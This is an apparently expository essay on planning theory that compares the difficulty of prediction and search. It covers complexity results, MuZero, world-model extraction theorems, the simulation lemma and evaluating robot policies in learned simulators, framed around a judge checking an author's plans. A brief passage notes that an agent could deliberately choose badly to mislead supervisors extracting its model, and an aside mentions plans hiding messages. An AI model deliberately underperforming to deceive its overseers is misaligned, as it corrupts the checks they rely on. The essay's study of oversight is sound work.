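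Someone judging a fixed braking plan could run a thousand rollouts with 6,000 calls, provided the author hands over the result of the search. If the author's policy is to run a new search at every step, the judge has to run all those searches in every rollout.

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) notes that a planner that can use the simulator only as a black box cannot avoid the exponential growth in computation in the worst case. It proposes a method for problems with continuously varying quantities, in which different branches share the same sampled situations instead of each drawing its own. As with the braking plans that began alike, sharing work between similar cases can sometimes save a great deal of computation.

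When a planner has no simulator and must learn from experience, computation can be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of data. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) describes problems of this kind. The planner knows a short list of d numbers that describe each situation and each possible action. It also knows that the right value functions are weighted sums of those numbers, but it doesn't know the weights. Earlier work had shown that the amount of experience it needs to find a good policy grows only as a fixed power of d, however many situations there are. Kane and colleagues proved that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can find such a policy in time that grows only as a fixed power of d, unless NP = RP. RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly, and most experts doubt that it contains all of NP.

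The proof turns a well-known puzzle, 3-SAT, into a planning problem. The goal of the puzzle is to set many true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and at least one of them must have its named value. In the planning problem, a situation is a complete setting of the variables. The planner is shown a condition that currently fails and chooses which of its three variables to flip. At least one of the three choices brings it closer to the solution, but it can't tell which. It gets a large reward for reaching the solution and almost nothing otherwise, so a good policy would also solve the puzzle.

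Kane, Lovett and colleagues strengthened the result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023). They showed that the computing time grows exponentially with both d and the horizon, assuming that no randomized algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time.

Anyone given a solution can quickly check it against the conditions, so these problems fit the search view very well. But Kane and colleagues built them to be hard, and knowing in advance that the value function has such a simple form is a lot of information. The result shows that search can be the whole difficulty, but it doesn't show how often that is the case.

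A third obstacle is that even when a planner's model is simple, the best policy may be too complicated for a neural network to store. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an example in which each state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. There are two actions. The first doubles the number and drops anything before the binary point, which moves every digit one place to the left. The second does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly the number of steps that matter. The planner receives a reward whenever the first digit after the point is 1, and taking the second action slightly reduces the reward.

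When H = 4 and the number is 0.01100, the second action shifts the digits to give 0.1100, then adds 0.0001 to give 0.1101. The new 1 at the end reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward. If the fifth digit had been 1, it would have moved into that place anyway, and the planner would have done better to take the other action, which has a smaller penalty. So the best policy is to take the second action only when digit H + 1 is 0.

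The graph of either action's effect consists of at most three straight lines. The best policy switches between the two actions so often that its graph has 2^(H+1) pieces, more than two million when H is 20. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A neural network with a fixed number of layers would need exponential width to represent such a policy. A planner that uses the model to look k steps ahead before consulting a learned value function can produce a policy with 2^k times as many pieces as that function. Checking a proposed list of actions takes a few doublings.

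However, the policy is complicated only when complexity is measured by the number of straight pieces. It can be stated in one sentence as a rule about one binary digit. Dong and colleagues also found complicated value functions in a fair share of randomly generated problems with simple dynamics, which suggests that their example isn't a rare exception. They point out that the reverse can also happen when rewards depend on only part of a situation, because the rest can behave in arbitrarily complicated ways while the value function stays simple.

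### Checking plans under uncertainty

The theory gives less support to the search view when a plan has to work despite uncertainty. A *conformant* plan is a fixed list of actions that must succeed from every possible starting situation, with no observations along the way. Suppose an engineer has to restart a plant in which each of forty valves may be open or closed. There are 2^40 possible starting situations, or about 1.1 trillion, and a judge who checks them separately needs a rollout for each. The judge can reject the plan after finding one situation in which it fails, but to approve it must know that no such situation exists, as with the plan that might contain a hidden message.

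*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that checking conformant plans remains hard even when they are short. A program that checks a plan may have a perfect model and lack only the time to work out what the model implies.

Finding such plans is harder too. According to *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021), finding a conformant plan of limited length is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some plan passes a quick test in every possible circumstance, whereas for a problem in NP the plan has to pass only one quick test. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* reports a result by Hudson Turner that the problem can be this hard even for plans of a single action. Haslum and Jonsson showed that without a limit on plan length, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE,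 where even the memory required can grow exponentially. The planner has to keep track of the set of situations it might be in, and with five unknown facts there are more than four billion such sets.

If the planner knows how likely each outcome is, it can accept a plan that succeeds often enough. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* gives the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time, and building the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. Digging twice and then building succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4, or about 44 percent. A plan that digs up to three times, stopping as soon as there is a moat, and then builds succeeds about 47 percent of the time.

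That takes a few lines of arithmetic because only two facts matter. With sixty facts, the judge may have to add up probabilities over more than a quintillion situations. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fixed list of actions succeeds with more than a given probability is *PP-complete*. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities have some property, and it includes every problem in NP. So in the worst case, checking a plan when chance is involved is at least as hard as finding a short plan when everything is certain.

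Finding such a plan is complete for the class NP^PP, which roughly means guessing a plan and then doing a PP check on it. The check is part of the author's work as well, so finding should still be harder. In some settings, though, the theory puts checking and finding in the same class:

| Setting | Checking a plan | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, short plans | quick | NP-complete | Haslum and Jonsson |
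| Chance, with every situation listed separately | quick | NP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Chance, with situations described by facts | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Situations described by facts, and plans that may contain loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Littman and colleagues |

The second and third rows differ only in how the problem is written down. If every situation is listed, checking a plan is quick relative to the length of the list, but a problem with sixty true-or-false facts would need a list of about a quintillion entries. The result in the last row holds even when actions have no random outcomes. Checking a plan there is a milder relative of the halting problem, because a short plan can have a very long rollout. For example, an instruction to keep pressing whichever lamp switch works fits on one line but runs for a quintillion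 steps.

Checking a plan can also be hard for reasons unrelated to uncertainty or loops. Some planners use rules for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and accept only plans that those rules could have produced. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) shows that checking a list of actions against such rules is NP-complete even in a severely restricted case. The checker has to search for a way the large tasks could have led to those actions, unless the plan comes with that breakdown. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber found that checking is PSPACE-hard when a plan's actions change what different people know, as in a negotiation where only one party hears an offer.

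These results are less discouraging than they look, because most judges can accept an estimate. Littman and colleagues note that drawing a random next situation is easy in their format even when exact probabilities are hard to compute. Ten thousand simulated runs estimate the probability of success with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. If the pass mark is 90 percent and the true probability is 95 percent, that is precise enough. Exact computation becomes necessary when the margin between the true probability and the pass mark is extremely small.

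Sampling also works for the plant with forty valves if the judge can tolerate rare failures. A thousand random tests will almost certainly reveal a failure if the plan fails in 1 percent of the starting situations, but miss it if the plan fails in only one of the 1.1 trillion. If a plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster on each run, the judge would need about three billion simulated runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

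## The case that prediction and search cannot be separated

People who disagree about whether prediction or search is the harder part of planning usually agree that the two are separate. They are separate in a planner that runs candidate plans through a simulator, because an engineer can point to the code for each. Newer systems can be harder to divide this way. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that video generators and world-action models have blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and choosing actions.

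If prediction and search are one thing, it makes little sense to ask which is harder. Four arguments suggest that they are. Engineers can train a model to predict only what one planner needs, a network can store the results of past searches, predicting what other people will do can require search, and so can building a model.

### Models that predict only what the planner needs

World models are usually fitted to recorded data so that the situations they predict match the ones that occurred, regardless of how the planner will use the predictions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model with limited capacity should use that capacity to represent what the planner needs.

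Their definition concerns planners that combine a model with a value function v. To evaluate a policy in a situation s, such a planner calculates

the average of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

over the actions a that the policy might take and the next situations s′ that the model predicts. Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if this calculation gives the same answer with both models for every policy and function in those sets.

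Value-equivalent models can make different predictions. Suppose an action always leads to a situation worth 6. A model that predicts equal chances of a situation worth 2 and one worth 10 is wrong, but its average is correct, so a planner that uses only the average value does just as well with it. If the objective changes so that the situation worth 10 is now worth 4, the model's average falls to 3, while the correct value is still 6.

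The more uses a model has to serve, the fewer ways it can differ from the true dynamics. In an environment with 20 situations and five actions, the dynamics consist of 1,900 independent probabilities. Suppose a model must give correct answers for all five actions and for ten value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Grimm and colleagues prove a formula that implies at most 1,000 of those probabilities remain free. With twenty such functions, the model must match the true dynamics exactly.

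Grimm and colleagues also compared the two ways of learning a model. They collected data by acting at random, fitted one model to the recorded transitions and another for value equivalence, and tested the policy computed from each in the real environment. The tasks included moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent model generally produced the better policy, and in the first two tasks its advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity.

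So the best model for a planner can depend on how the planner searches. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise criticizes classical methods because they may model aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. But this dependence arises because the model has limited capacity and has to serve only some policies and value functions. A model that has to serve all of them must be the true model, which is the same for every planner.

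### How MuZero learns its model

Grimm and colleagues count MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of value equivalence. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The *representation function* turns past observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
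- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy, in the form of a probability for each action, and a value.

To choose an action, MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures one at a time, favoring promising ones. The policy guides which actions to try, and the value estimates how well the game will go after the last simulated step. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then picked each action with probability proportional to how often the search had tried it.

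Training works as follows:

1. The program takes a stretch of recorded play and turns the observations at its start into a hidden state.
2. It runs the dynamics function forward for five steps, using the actions that the player really took.
3. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward received.
4. It compares the predicted value with the final result of the game. In Atari games, which can go on for a long time, it uses the next several rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows.
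5. It compares the predicted policy with the proportions in which the search tried each action.
6. It adds up these errors and adjusts all three functions together to reduce the total.

MuZero's total training loss doesn't measure whether a hidden state matches a later observation. The hidden state therefore doesn't need enough information to reconstruct the screen or the board, and it can leave out anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values and policies. This is efficient, but it is unclear how well the model would evaluate a plan unlike any that MuZero's own search would consider.

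Prediction and search depend on each other here more than in an ordinary planner, because the search uses the three functions and its results then become targets for training them. With this combination, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules built in, at chess and the Japanese board game shogi, and did slightly better at Go.

Even so, MuZero uses much the same search procedure as AlphaZero, but runs it on a learned model instead of the real rules.

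### Search stored in a network

A policy network trained to match the results of searches stores some of what those searches found. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a trained MuZero on Atari games with a single simulation, so it chose actions from the policy network alone. It still played well, and they suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. More simulations helped slightly, up to about 100. Extra search helped much more in Go.

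MuZero can learn from small searches. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, it learned an effective policy when trained with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, though training with more simulations produced a much better policy.

A value function also stores the results of search, which is why an exact one saved the cart's controller so many model calls. Someone who examined only the trained network might find no lookahead or explicit model and conclude that acting well requires neither.

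But storing the results of searches only moves the computation to training, and those results are most reliable in situations similar to the ones the searches covered. Stored results often help a judge, who can roll out a policy network without repeating the author's search at every step.

An older dispute is whether an agent can also do without a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can come from repeatedly sensing and acting, without any internal representation of the environment. Many later systems seem to support his view because they handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model, but they may have learned an implicit one.

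### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent has to learn a model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations and at least two actions. The agent can get from any situation to any other, the probabilities never change, and the agent can see everything about the current situation.
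- The agent accepts goals as instructions. Given the same goal and the same history, it always takes the same action.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain next situation. The theorem states that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

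|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent gets better or can handle longer sequences. Suppose an agent achieves goals with up to 1,001 subgoals at least half as often as the best possible agent. If p is one half, the estimate will be within about 3 percentage points.

The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a hospital robot calls an elevator with a worn button that registers a press 70 percent of the time. The experimenter tells the robot to press the button on ten separate occasions and lets it aim for either at most r successful presses or more than r. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals.

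When r is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65 percent, so a good robot chooses "more." When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 percent, so it chooses "at most." We can infer from this change alone, without asking the robot for a probability, that the button works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. More presses would narrow the range.

The result depends on the agent having a range of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action, it can act perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The policy of an agent with one fixed goal can't reveal much either. With 20 situations and five actions, a policy that depends only on the current situation carries at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to specify 1,900 probabilities with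 any precision.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment of that size. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard of competence. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and they got closer as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the method can work even when agents fail at some goals, at least in a tiny environment.

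### Objections to the theorem

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They consider agents whose goal and current situation fully determine their next action. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any δ below 1 it fails to meet the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't refute the theorem, which requires competence only up to a chosen depth, but it undercuts the hope of getting an ever more accurate model from an imperfect agent by setting it deeper goals.

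Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. Success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, and an agent can do well with a completely wrong model of things it never needs. For transitions that pass their test, they guarantee an error of at most about 0.8 percentage points when p is one half, n is 100 and δ is 1 percent, compared with about 7 from the original theorem. But their algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so a judge who doesn't already know that probability can't use the algorithm to confirm that an agent has a step right.

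Other assumptions matter less than they first seemed to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and to agents that sometimes act at random, though for these agents the estimate is less accurate and δ must be below one half. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) reaches a similar conclusion about partly observed environments, provided the experimenter can reset the environment and test the agent repeatedly.

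A more basic limit, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet all the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could recover the dynamics from it, even though the table makes no predictions. Whoever filled in the table would have needed to know the dynamics or do a great deal of trial and error.

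The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that capable agents can do without knowledge of how the world works. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder. The minimum difficulty supports the view that prediction is the hard part, but search could be harder still if training an agent is much harder than learning a model.

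Richens and colleagues also hope supervisors could use such methods to extract a model from an agent that knows more than they do, which would give a judge some of the knowledge behind a plan. But extracting the model would take a vast number of queries in any realistic environment, and the guarantee holds only if the agent really tries to achieve the test goals. An agent that chose badly on purpose could make the button look more or less reliable than it is.

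### Opponents who plan

Predicting what follows from an action is harder when someone else can respond. In chess, the rules determine the exact position after every move. Suppose White has a four-move plan with an answer ready for anything Black does, and Black has 30 possible replies to each move. The game can then go in 30^4, or 810,000, different ways. Checking whether the plan works against every defense may require looking at all of them, even with a perfect model of the rules.

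If White also has 30 options at each move, an author who compares all of them faces 30^8 lines of play, or about 656 billion, which is 810,000 times as many as the judge examines. But the author can use alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut that skips lines that can't affect the choice. In the best case, it leaves about 1.6 million lines, twice as many as the judge examines. Reaching the best case requires the author to look at the best moves first, and a network that stores past searches helps the author find them.

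Someone judging a move by White in chess would need to follow only one line of play if they knew how Black would reply. But if Black is a strong player, predicting the reply means finding a good move for Black, which depends on how White would answer it, and so on. The model of Black then includes a search. A network trained on Black's earlier games could guess the reply in one pass, but only because it had stored some of the results of Black's thinking.

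Much the same happens outside games. Chu and colleagues note that in social settings, coordination among several agents affects an action's consequences. A shop thinking of cutting its prices has to predict what the shop across the street will do. This is easy if the competitor always charges 10 percent above cost, but if the competitor thinks ahead, the shop may have to work through the competitor's options as well as its own.

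The argument holds where other people plan and their plans matter. In those cases a world model can contain a search, but it is a search for the other person's best action rather than the planner's. Researchers can still test the model separately from the planner's own search. For example, they can compare a model of Black with Black's past games without looking for a good move for White.

### Searching for a better model

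Building a model can take search too. Training a neural network means searching for weights that fit the data. Scientists search through hypotheses and have to decide which experiments to run. In their classification of world models, Chu and colleagues reserve the highest level for systems that do some of this themselves. When predictions keep failing in ways a new plan can't fix, such a system gathers evidence, revises its model and tests the revision before relying on it.

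Suppose the cart keeps missing the dock, and there are twenty possible faults, any number of which may be present. That makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A yes-or-no test isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of them, so finding the right combination takes at least 20 tests in the worst case. Choosing tests that divide the possibilities evenly is itself a planning problem, and to solve it the planner has to predict the possible results of each test.

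The world model also depends on the planner, because the planner's choices determine what data it collects. If a cart never brakes fully, there will be no data on how its brakes behave at full pressure. Chu and colleagues point out that this dependence can help, because experience gathered while pursuing a task improves the model most where decisions depend on it.

A program can even mix the two searches. It might start with a rough plan, draw several candidate models at random, and score each by how well it explains the data. It would then adjust the plan to do better in the models that scored well, and repeat. Such a program could reach the same plan as an ordinary planner without storing a best model, although it would generally need more computation.

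However, the program would still use one kind of score for how well a model explains the data and another for how well a plan meets the objective. A planner should give evidence that the brakes are worn the same weight whether the cart is supposed to stop at the dock or drive past it.

### What remains of the question

The best reply to all four arguments is that prediction and search are roles, which can remain distinct even when one network performs both. Chu and colleagues take this view, treating world models and agents as closely coupled components with different functions.

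Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from a model and the agent's policy. Their theorem covers the remaining case, recovering the model from a policy and a variety of goals.

Prediction and search have different roles, so researchers can often change one and hold the other fixed. They can run more simulations in MuZero's search with the same network. They could also replace its dynamics function with a program that uses the real rules to find the next position and passes it to the representation function. Comparing the results would show how much the learned model's errors reduce performance. A policy network with no lookahead has no separate model to replace, but researchers can give it a new goal in a familiar environment. A planner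 with an accurate world model can work out how to pursue a new goal without further experience.

This leaves the narrower question of how much better predictions would improve a particular planner's plans on a particular task, and how much more search would. Sometimes even that has no simple answer. Suppose a planner succeeds 40 percent of the time, 45 percent with more search, 50 percent with a perfect model and 90 percent with both. Most of the improvement comes from combining the two changes, so there is no fair way to divide it between them. If one change helps far more than the other, it is reasonable to call the part it improves the hard part.

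A planner can combine prediction and search without restricting how a judge checks its plans. If MuZero proposed a list of moves, a judge could play them out using the rules of the game, without knowing anything about MuZero's hidden states. But the judge couldn't easily reuse the predictions behind the proposal, because those hidden states have no fixed meaning outside MuZero's own networks. A judge who lacked the rules would therefore have trouble learning them from MuZero.

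## Whether judging one plan takes a smaller model than making it

A judge that can't use MuZero's hidden states needs another world model, but that model may not need to cover as much. The author of a plan has to predict the results of many candidates, including those it discards, while the judge needs accurate predictions only about the plan the author submits. If the plan is to stop the cart by braking fully from the first step, the judge has to know what full braking does at speeds between 1 meter per second and zero. A model that gets this right leads to the right verdict, even if it is wrong about gentle braking.

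A model that judges a plan can be worse than the model that made it at predicting almost everything and still judge that particular plan correctly. But small errors in predicting each step can add up to a large error about the whole plan, because each prediction starts from the result of the one before.

### How errors add up over a plan

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how wrong the total can be. Suppose a plan runs for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The judge knows the starting situation and the rewards, but has only an approximate model of what each action leads to. The lemma can measure the model's error on one step by *total variation*, the largest amount by which the model is wrong about the probability of any event. If a gripper really holds a cup 90 percent of the time and the model's figure is 89.9 percent,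 the error is 0.001. Let e be the largest error on any step. The proof goes like this:

1. The judge knows where the plan starts, so the prediction of the first reward is exact.
2. After one step, the model's probabilities for where the plan has led are off by at most e.
3. Each later step adds at most e. Applying the same dynamics to two sets of probabilities never moves them further apart, so the existing error can't grow by itself, and only the model's error on the new step adds to it. After t steps, the probabilities are off by at most t × e.
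4. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the expected reward at that point is also off by at most t × e.
5. Over all H rewards, the errors add up to at most e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)).

If V is the plan's true expected total and V̂ is the total that the model predicts, then

|V̂ − V| ≤ e × H(H − 1)/2

With e = 0.001, the prediction is off by at most 0.19 for a plan of 20 steps and at most 4.95 for a plan of 100 steps. The limit for the longer plan is 26 times as large, and it is about 5 percent of the most that plan could earn, compared with about 1 percent for the shorter plan.

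*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this formula overstates the possible error for very long plans, because it eventually lets the model be wrong about more than 100 percent of the probability. When the judge knows the rewards, the paper's tighter limit is H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e. With e = 0.001, the limit falls only from 4.95 to 4.79 at 100 steps, but from about 500 to 368 at 1,000 steps.

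They also give an example that reaches the limit. It amounts to a machine that earns 1 at every step and never fails, but the model used to judge it gives it a 0.001 chance per step of breaking down permanently. Each predicted breakdown wipes out all later rewards. If the model instead predicted that the machine would work again one step after each breakdown, its prediction for 100 steps would be off by only about 0.1. The lemma has to cover mistakes that nothing later can undo, but many plans allow some recovery.

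Total variation can also be too strict. If a model without randomness predicts that the cart will be moving at 0.80 meters per second and its real speed is 0.81, the error is 1, the maximum, though the difference hardly affects where the cart stops. Lobel and Parr mention related work on systems in which similar situations lead to similar results, which suits such cases better.

An error can also change the total reward more if it comes early in the plan. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, includes a form of the lemma that splits the total error into a contribution from each step. In a 100-step plan, an error of 0.001 on the first step can affect the 99 rewards that follow and change the total by up to 0.099, while the same error just before the last reward can change it by only 0.001.

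*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of this result for plans with no fixed end. It averages the model's error over only the situations and actions that the policy would meet inside the model, so a judge needs accuracy only there. The judge can therefore make a rollout, list the predictions the rollout relies on, and test those. For the cart, the list contains only full braking at various speeds, and one test stop covers all of it.

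This works because the judge has already seen the plan. A judge who must prepare before seeing the plan, and has no time for tests, needs a model that covers every kind of plan an author might submit. That could be nearly as much as the author's own model covers.

### Leaving a margin for error

A judge who knows a limit B on the error in a predicted score can leave a margin, as the judge of the sand piles did. If the pass mark is c, the judge approves a plan whose predicted score is at least c + B, rejects one whose predicted score is below c − B, and looks for more information in between. If a 100-step plan has to earn 60 and B is 4.95, the judge can safely approve it at a predicted score of 64.95 or more and reject it below 55.05. For a 20-step plan that has to earn 12, B is only 0.19, so the uncertain range is 11.81 to 12.19.

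Choosing between two plans can take twice the margin as judging one, because the model may score one too high and the other too low. Being certain which is better requires a predicted difference of more than 9.9 points at 100 steps, or 0.38 at 20. A smaller difference is often enough in practice, because the model may make similar errors on both plans. For example, if it scores both 3 points too low, it still ranks them correctly.

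Lobel and Parr show that a planner who picks the best-looking policy in a flawed model loses at most 2B compared with the truly best one, since the model could underrate the best policy by B and overrate the chosen one by B. By this measure, making a plan tolerates nearly as much error as judging one. But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate to within B about the best plan as well as the chosen one. Nobody knows beforehand which plan is best, so the planner's model has to be accurate about every plan that might be.

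The judge can reduce the error by approving a long plan in stages. Five reviews of 20 steps, each starting from a situation the judge has observed, have a combined error of at most 5 × 0.19 = 0.95, instead of 4.95 for a single review of all 100 steps. This supports Drexler's advice to carry out plans in small steps. However, a judge who looks only 20 steps ahead may approve a stage that earns a lot but leaves no good way to continue.

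### How much data the judge needs

A judge needs some idea of how large the model's errors are to leave the right margin for error, and estimating them usually takes data. Researchers have worked out how much data it takes to evaluate one policy and how much to find a good one. In the standard setting, they can try any action in any situation as often as they like and observe a randomly drawn result. They record how often each result occurs and use those frequencies as the model for planning.

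Suppose there are n situations and A possible actions. Later rewards count for less, so only about the next L steps matter much. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that this simple method finds a policy within g of the best possible total reward using about

n × A × L³/g²

draws, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that no method can do much better in the worst case, at least when g is no more than 1. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to every useful level of accuracy, with slight changes to the method.

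Li and colleagues also proved that evaluating a fixed policy takes about L³/g² draws for each action in each situation, the same as finding a good policy. But a fixed policy uses only one action in each situation, so evaluating it requires draws for only that action. The total is about n × L³/g² draws, which is smaller by a factor of A than the total for finding a good policy. If L is 100 and g is 10, then L³/g² is 10,000. With ten brake settings, finding a good policy takes on the order of 100,000 draws for each situation, and evaluating one takes about 10,000.

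The gap in data is much smaller than the gap in computation. With 20 situations and five actions, there are 5^20 policies, or about 95 trillion, yet finding a good one takes only about five times as much data as evaluating one, because each draw for an action in a situation provides information about every policy that takes that action there.

A factor of A, the number of possible actions, can still be large. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million possible actions, although a planner whose model generalizes from one movement to similar ones won't need data on them all. The theorems require accuracy from every situation, so the gap can exceed A if a plan is judged from only one starting point. Judging a plan that passes through 50 of 10,000 situations requires data on 50 combinations of situation and action. With ten actions, the planner may have to explore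 up to 100,000 combinations to be sure there is no better plan.

Even making a plan may not require an accurate model. With 10,000 situations and ten actions, a model of the dynamics has about a billion probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the method can find a nearly optimal policy from too few draws to estimate those probabilities accurately. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people can estimate a party's national share within a few points while revealing almost nothing about any one street. The planner needs good averages of future reward, which is also the idea behind value equivalence. Low error on every step, which the simulation lemma assumes, is enough for a good plan but isn't always necessary.

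The result for judges applies only if the policy doesn't depend on the judge's data. Agarwal and colleagues explain that when a planner picks a policy because it scores well in an estimated model, that score is a biased estimate of the policy's real value, since the policy may have benefited from lucky draws in the data. A judge who reuses the planner's data gets the same bias, but can avoid it by collecting new data.

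### What MuZero's model gets wrong

Few planners can try every action in every situation, so most learn from the situations their own behavior leads to. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects the learned model that MuZero uses for planning. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game *Breakout*. They saved each copy at several stages of training.

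The researchers compared the rewards the model predicted with the rewards the same behavior would actually earn. The model's predictions for the agent's current policy were very accurate over short horizons, but the error grew with longer ones. The longest horizon was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in *Breakout*.

They then tested the model on every possible series of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a series, the larger the model's error about it. The pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and it tried fewer alternatives.

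In a third test, He and colleagues used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This was less evident in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

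The errors that early models make about later policies are some of the most direct evidence that a weaker predictor can fail to recognize a better plan. But the early and late models are the same network at different stages of training, and the early one hasn't yet seen the situations that more skilled play leads to. Late models were also less accurate about early policies than about their own, so experience with similar plans seems to matter more than overall skill. The tasks were simple, and these 2023 results don't show how large the errors would be in today's systems.

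A judge who borrows the planner's model uses it on the kind of plan the planner tends to make, which is where the model works best. But the judge then mostly repeats the planner's calculation. If the model has the wrong figure for the brakes, both will use it, and their agreement adds no evidence that the figure is right.

The borrowed model is also unreliable for judging other people's plans. He et al. let MuZero search without its policy network, which normally directs the search toward familiar actions. Searching the learned model this way worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. A judge who used such a model to compare the author's plan with an outsider's could easily choose the wrong one.

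A judge whose model differs from the planner's can catch mistakes in the planner's model. The judge's model doesn't have to be better overall, but it does need data on that kind of plan. When the two models disagree, the judge still has to find out which is wrong, for example by doing a test stop with the cart.

### Judging robots inside learned simulators

Robotics researchers have begun to use separately trained world models to judge robot policies. A policy is typically a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. Testing one on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Researchers can instead connect the policy to a world model that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. The policy responds to the generated images with a movement,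 the model generates the next images, and so on. A person or another AI system then watches the video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using Veo 2, a video generator that they trained further on robot data. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, and ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. In ordinary conditions the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. A judge can therefore use it to choose the best version, but needs real trials to correct the bias before using it to decide whether a version succeeds 80 percent of the time.

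They also changed the scenes, for example by adding a colored cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that had done best in ordinary conditions, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most and extra toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86, where 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship.

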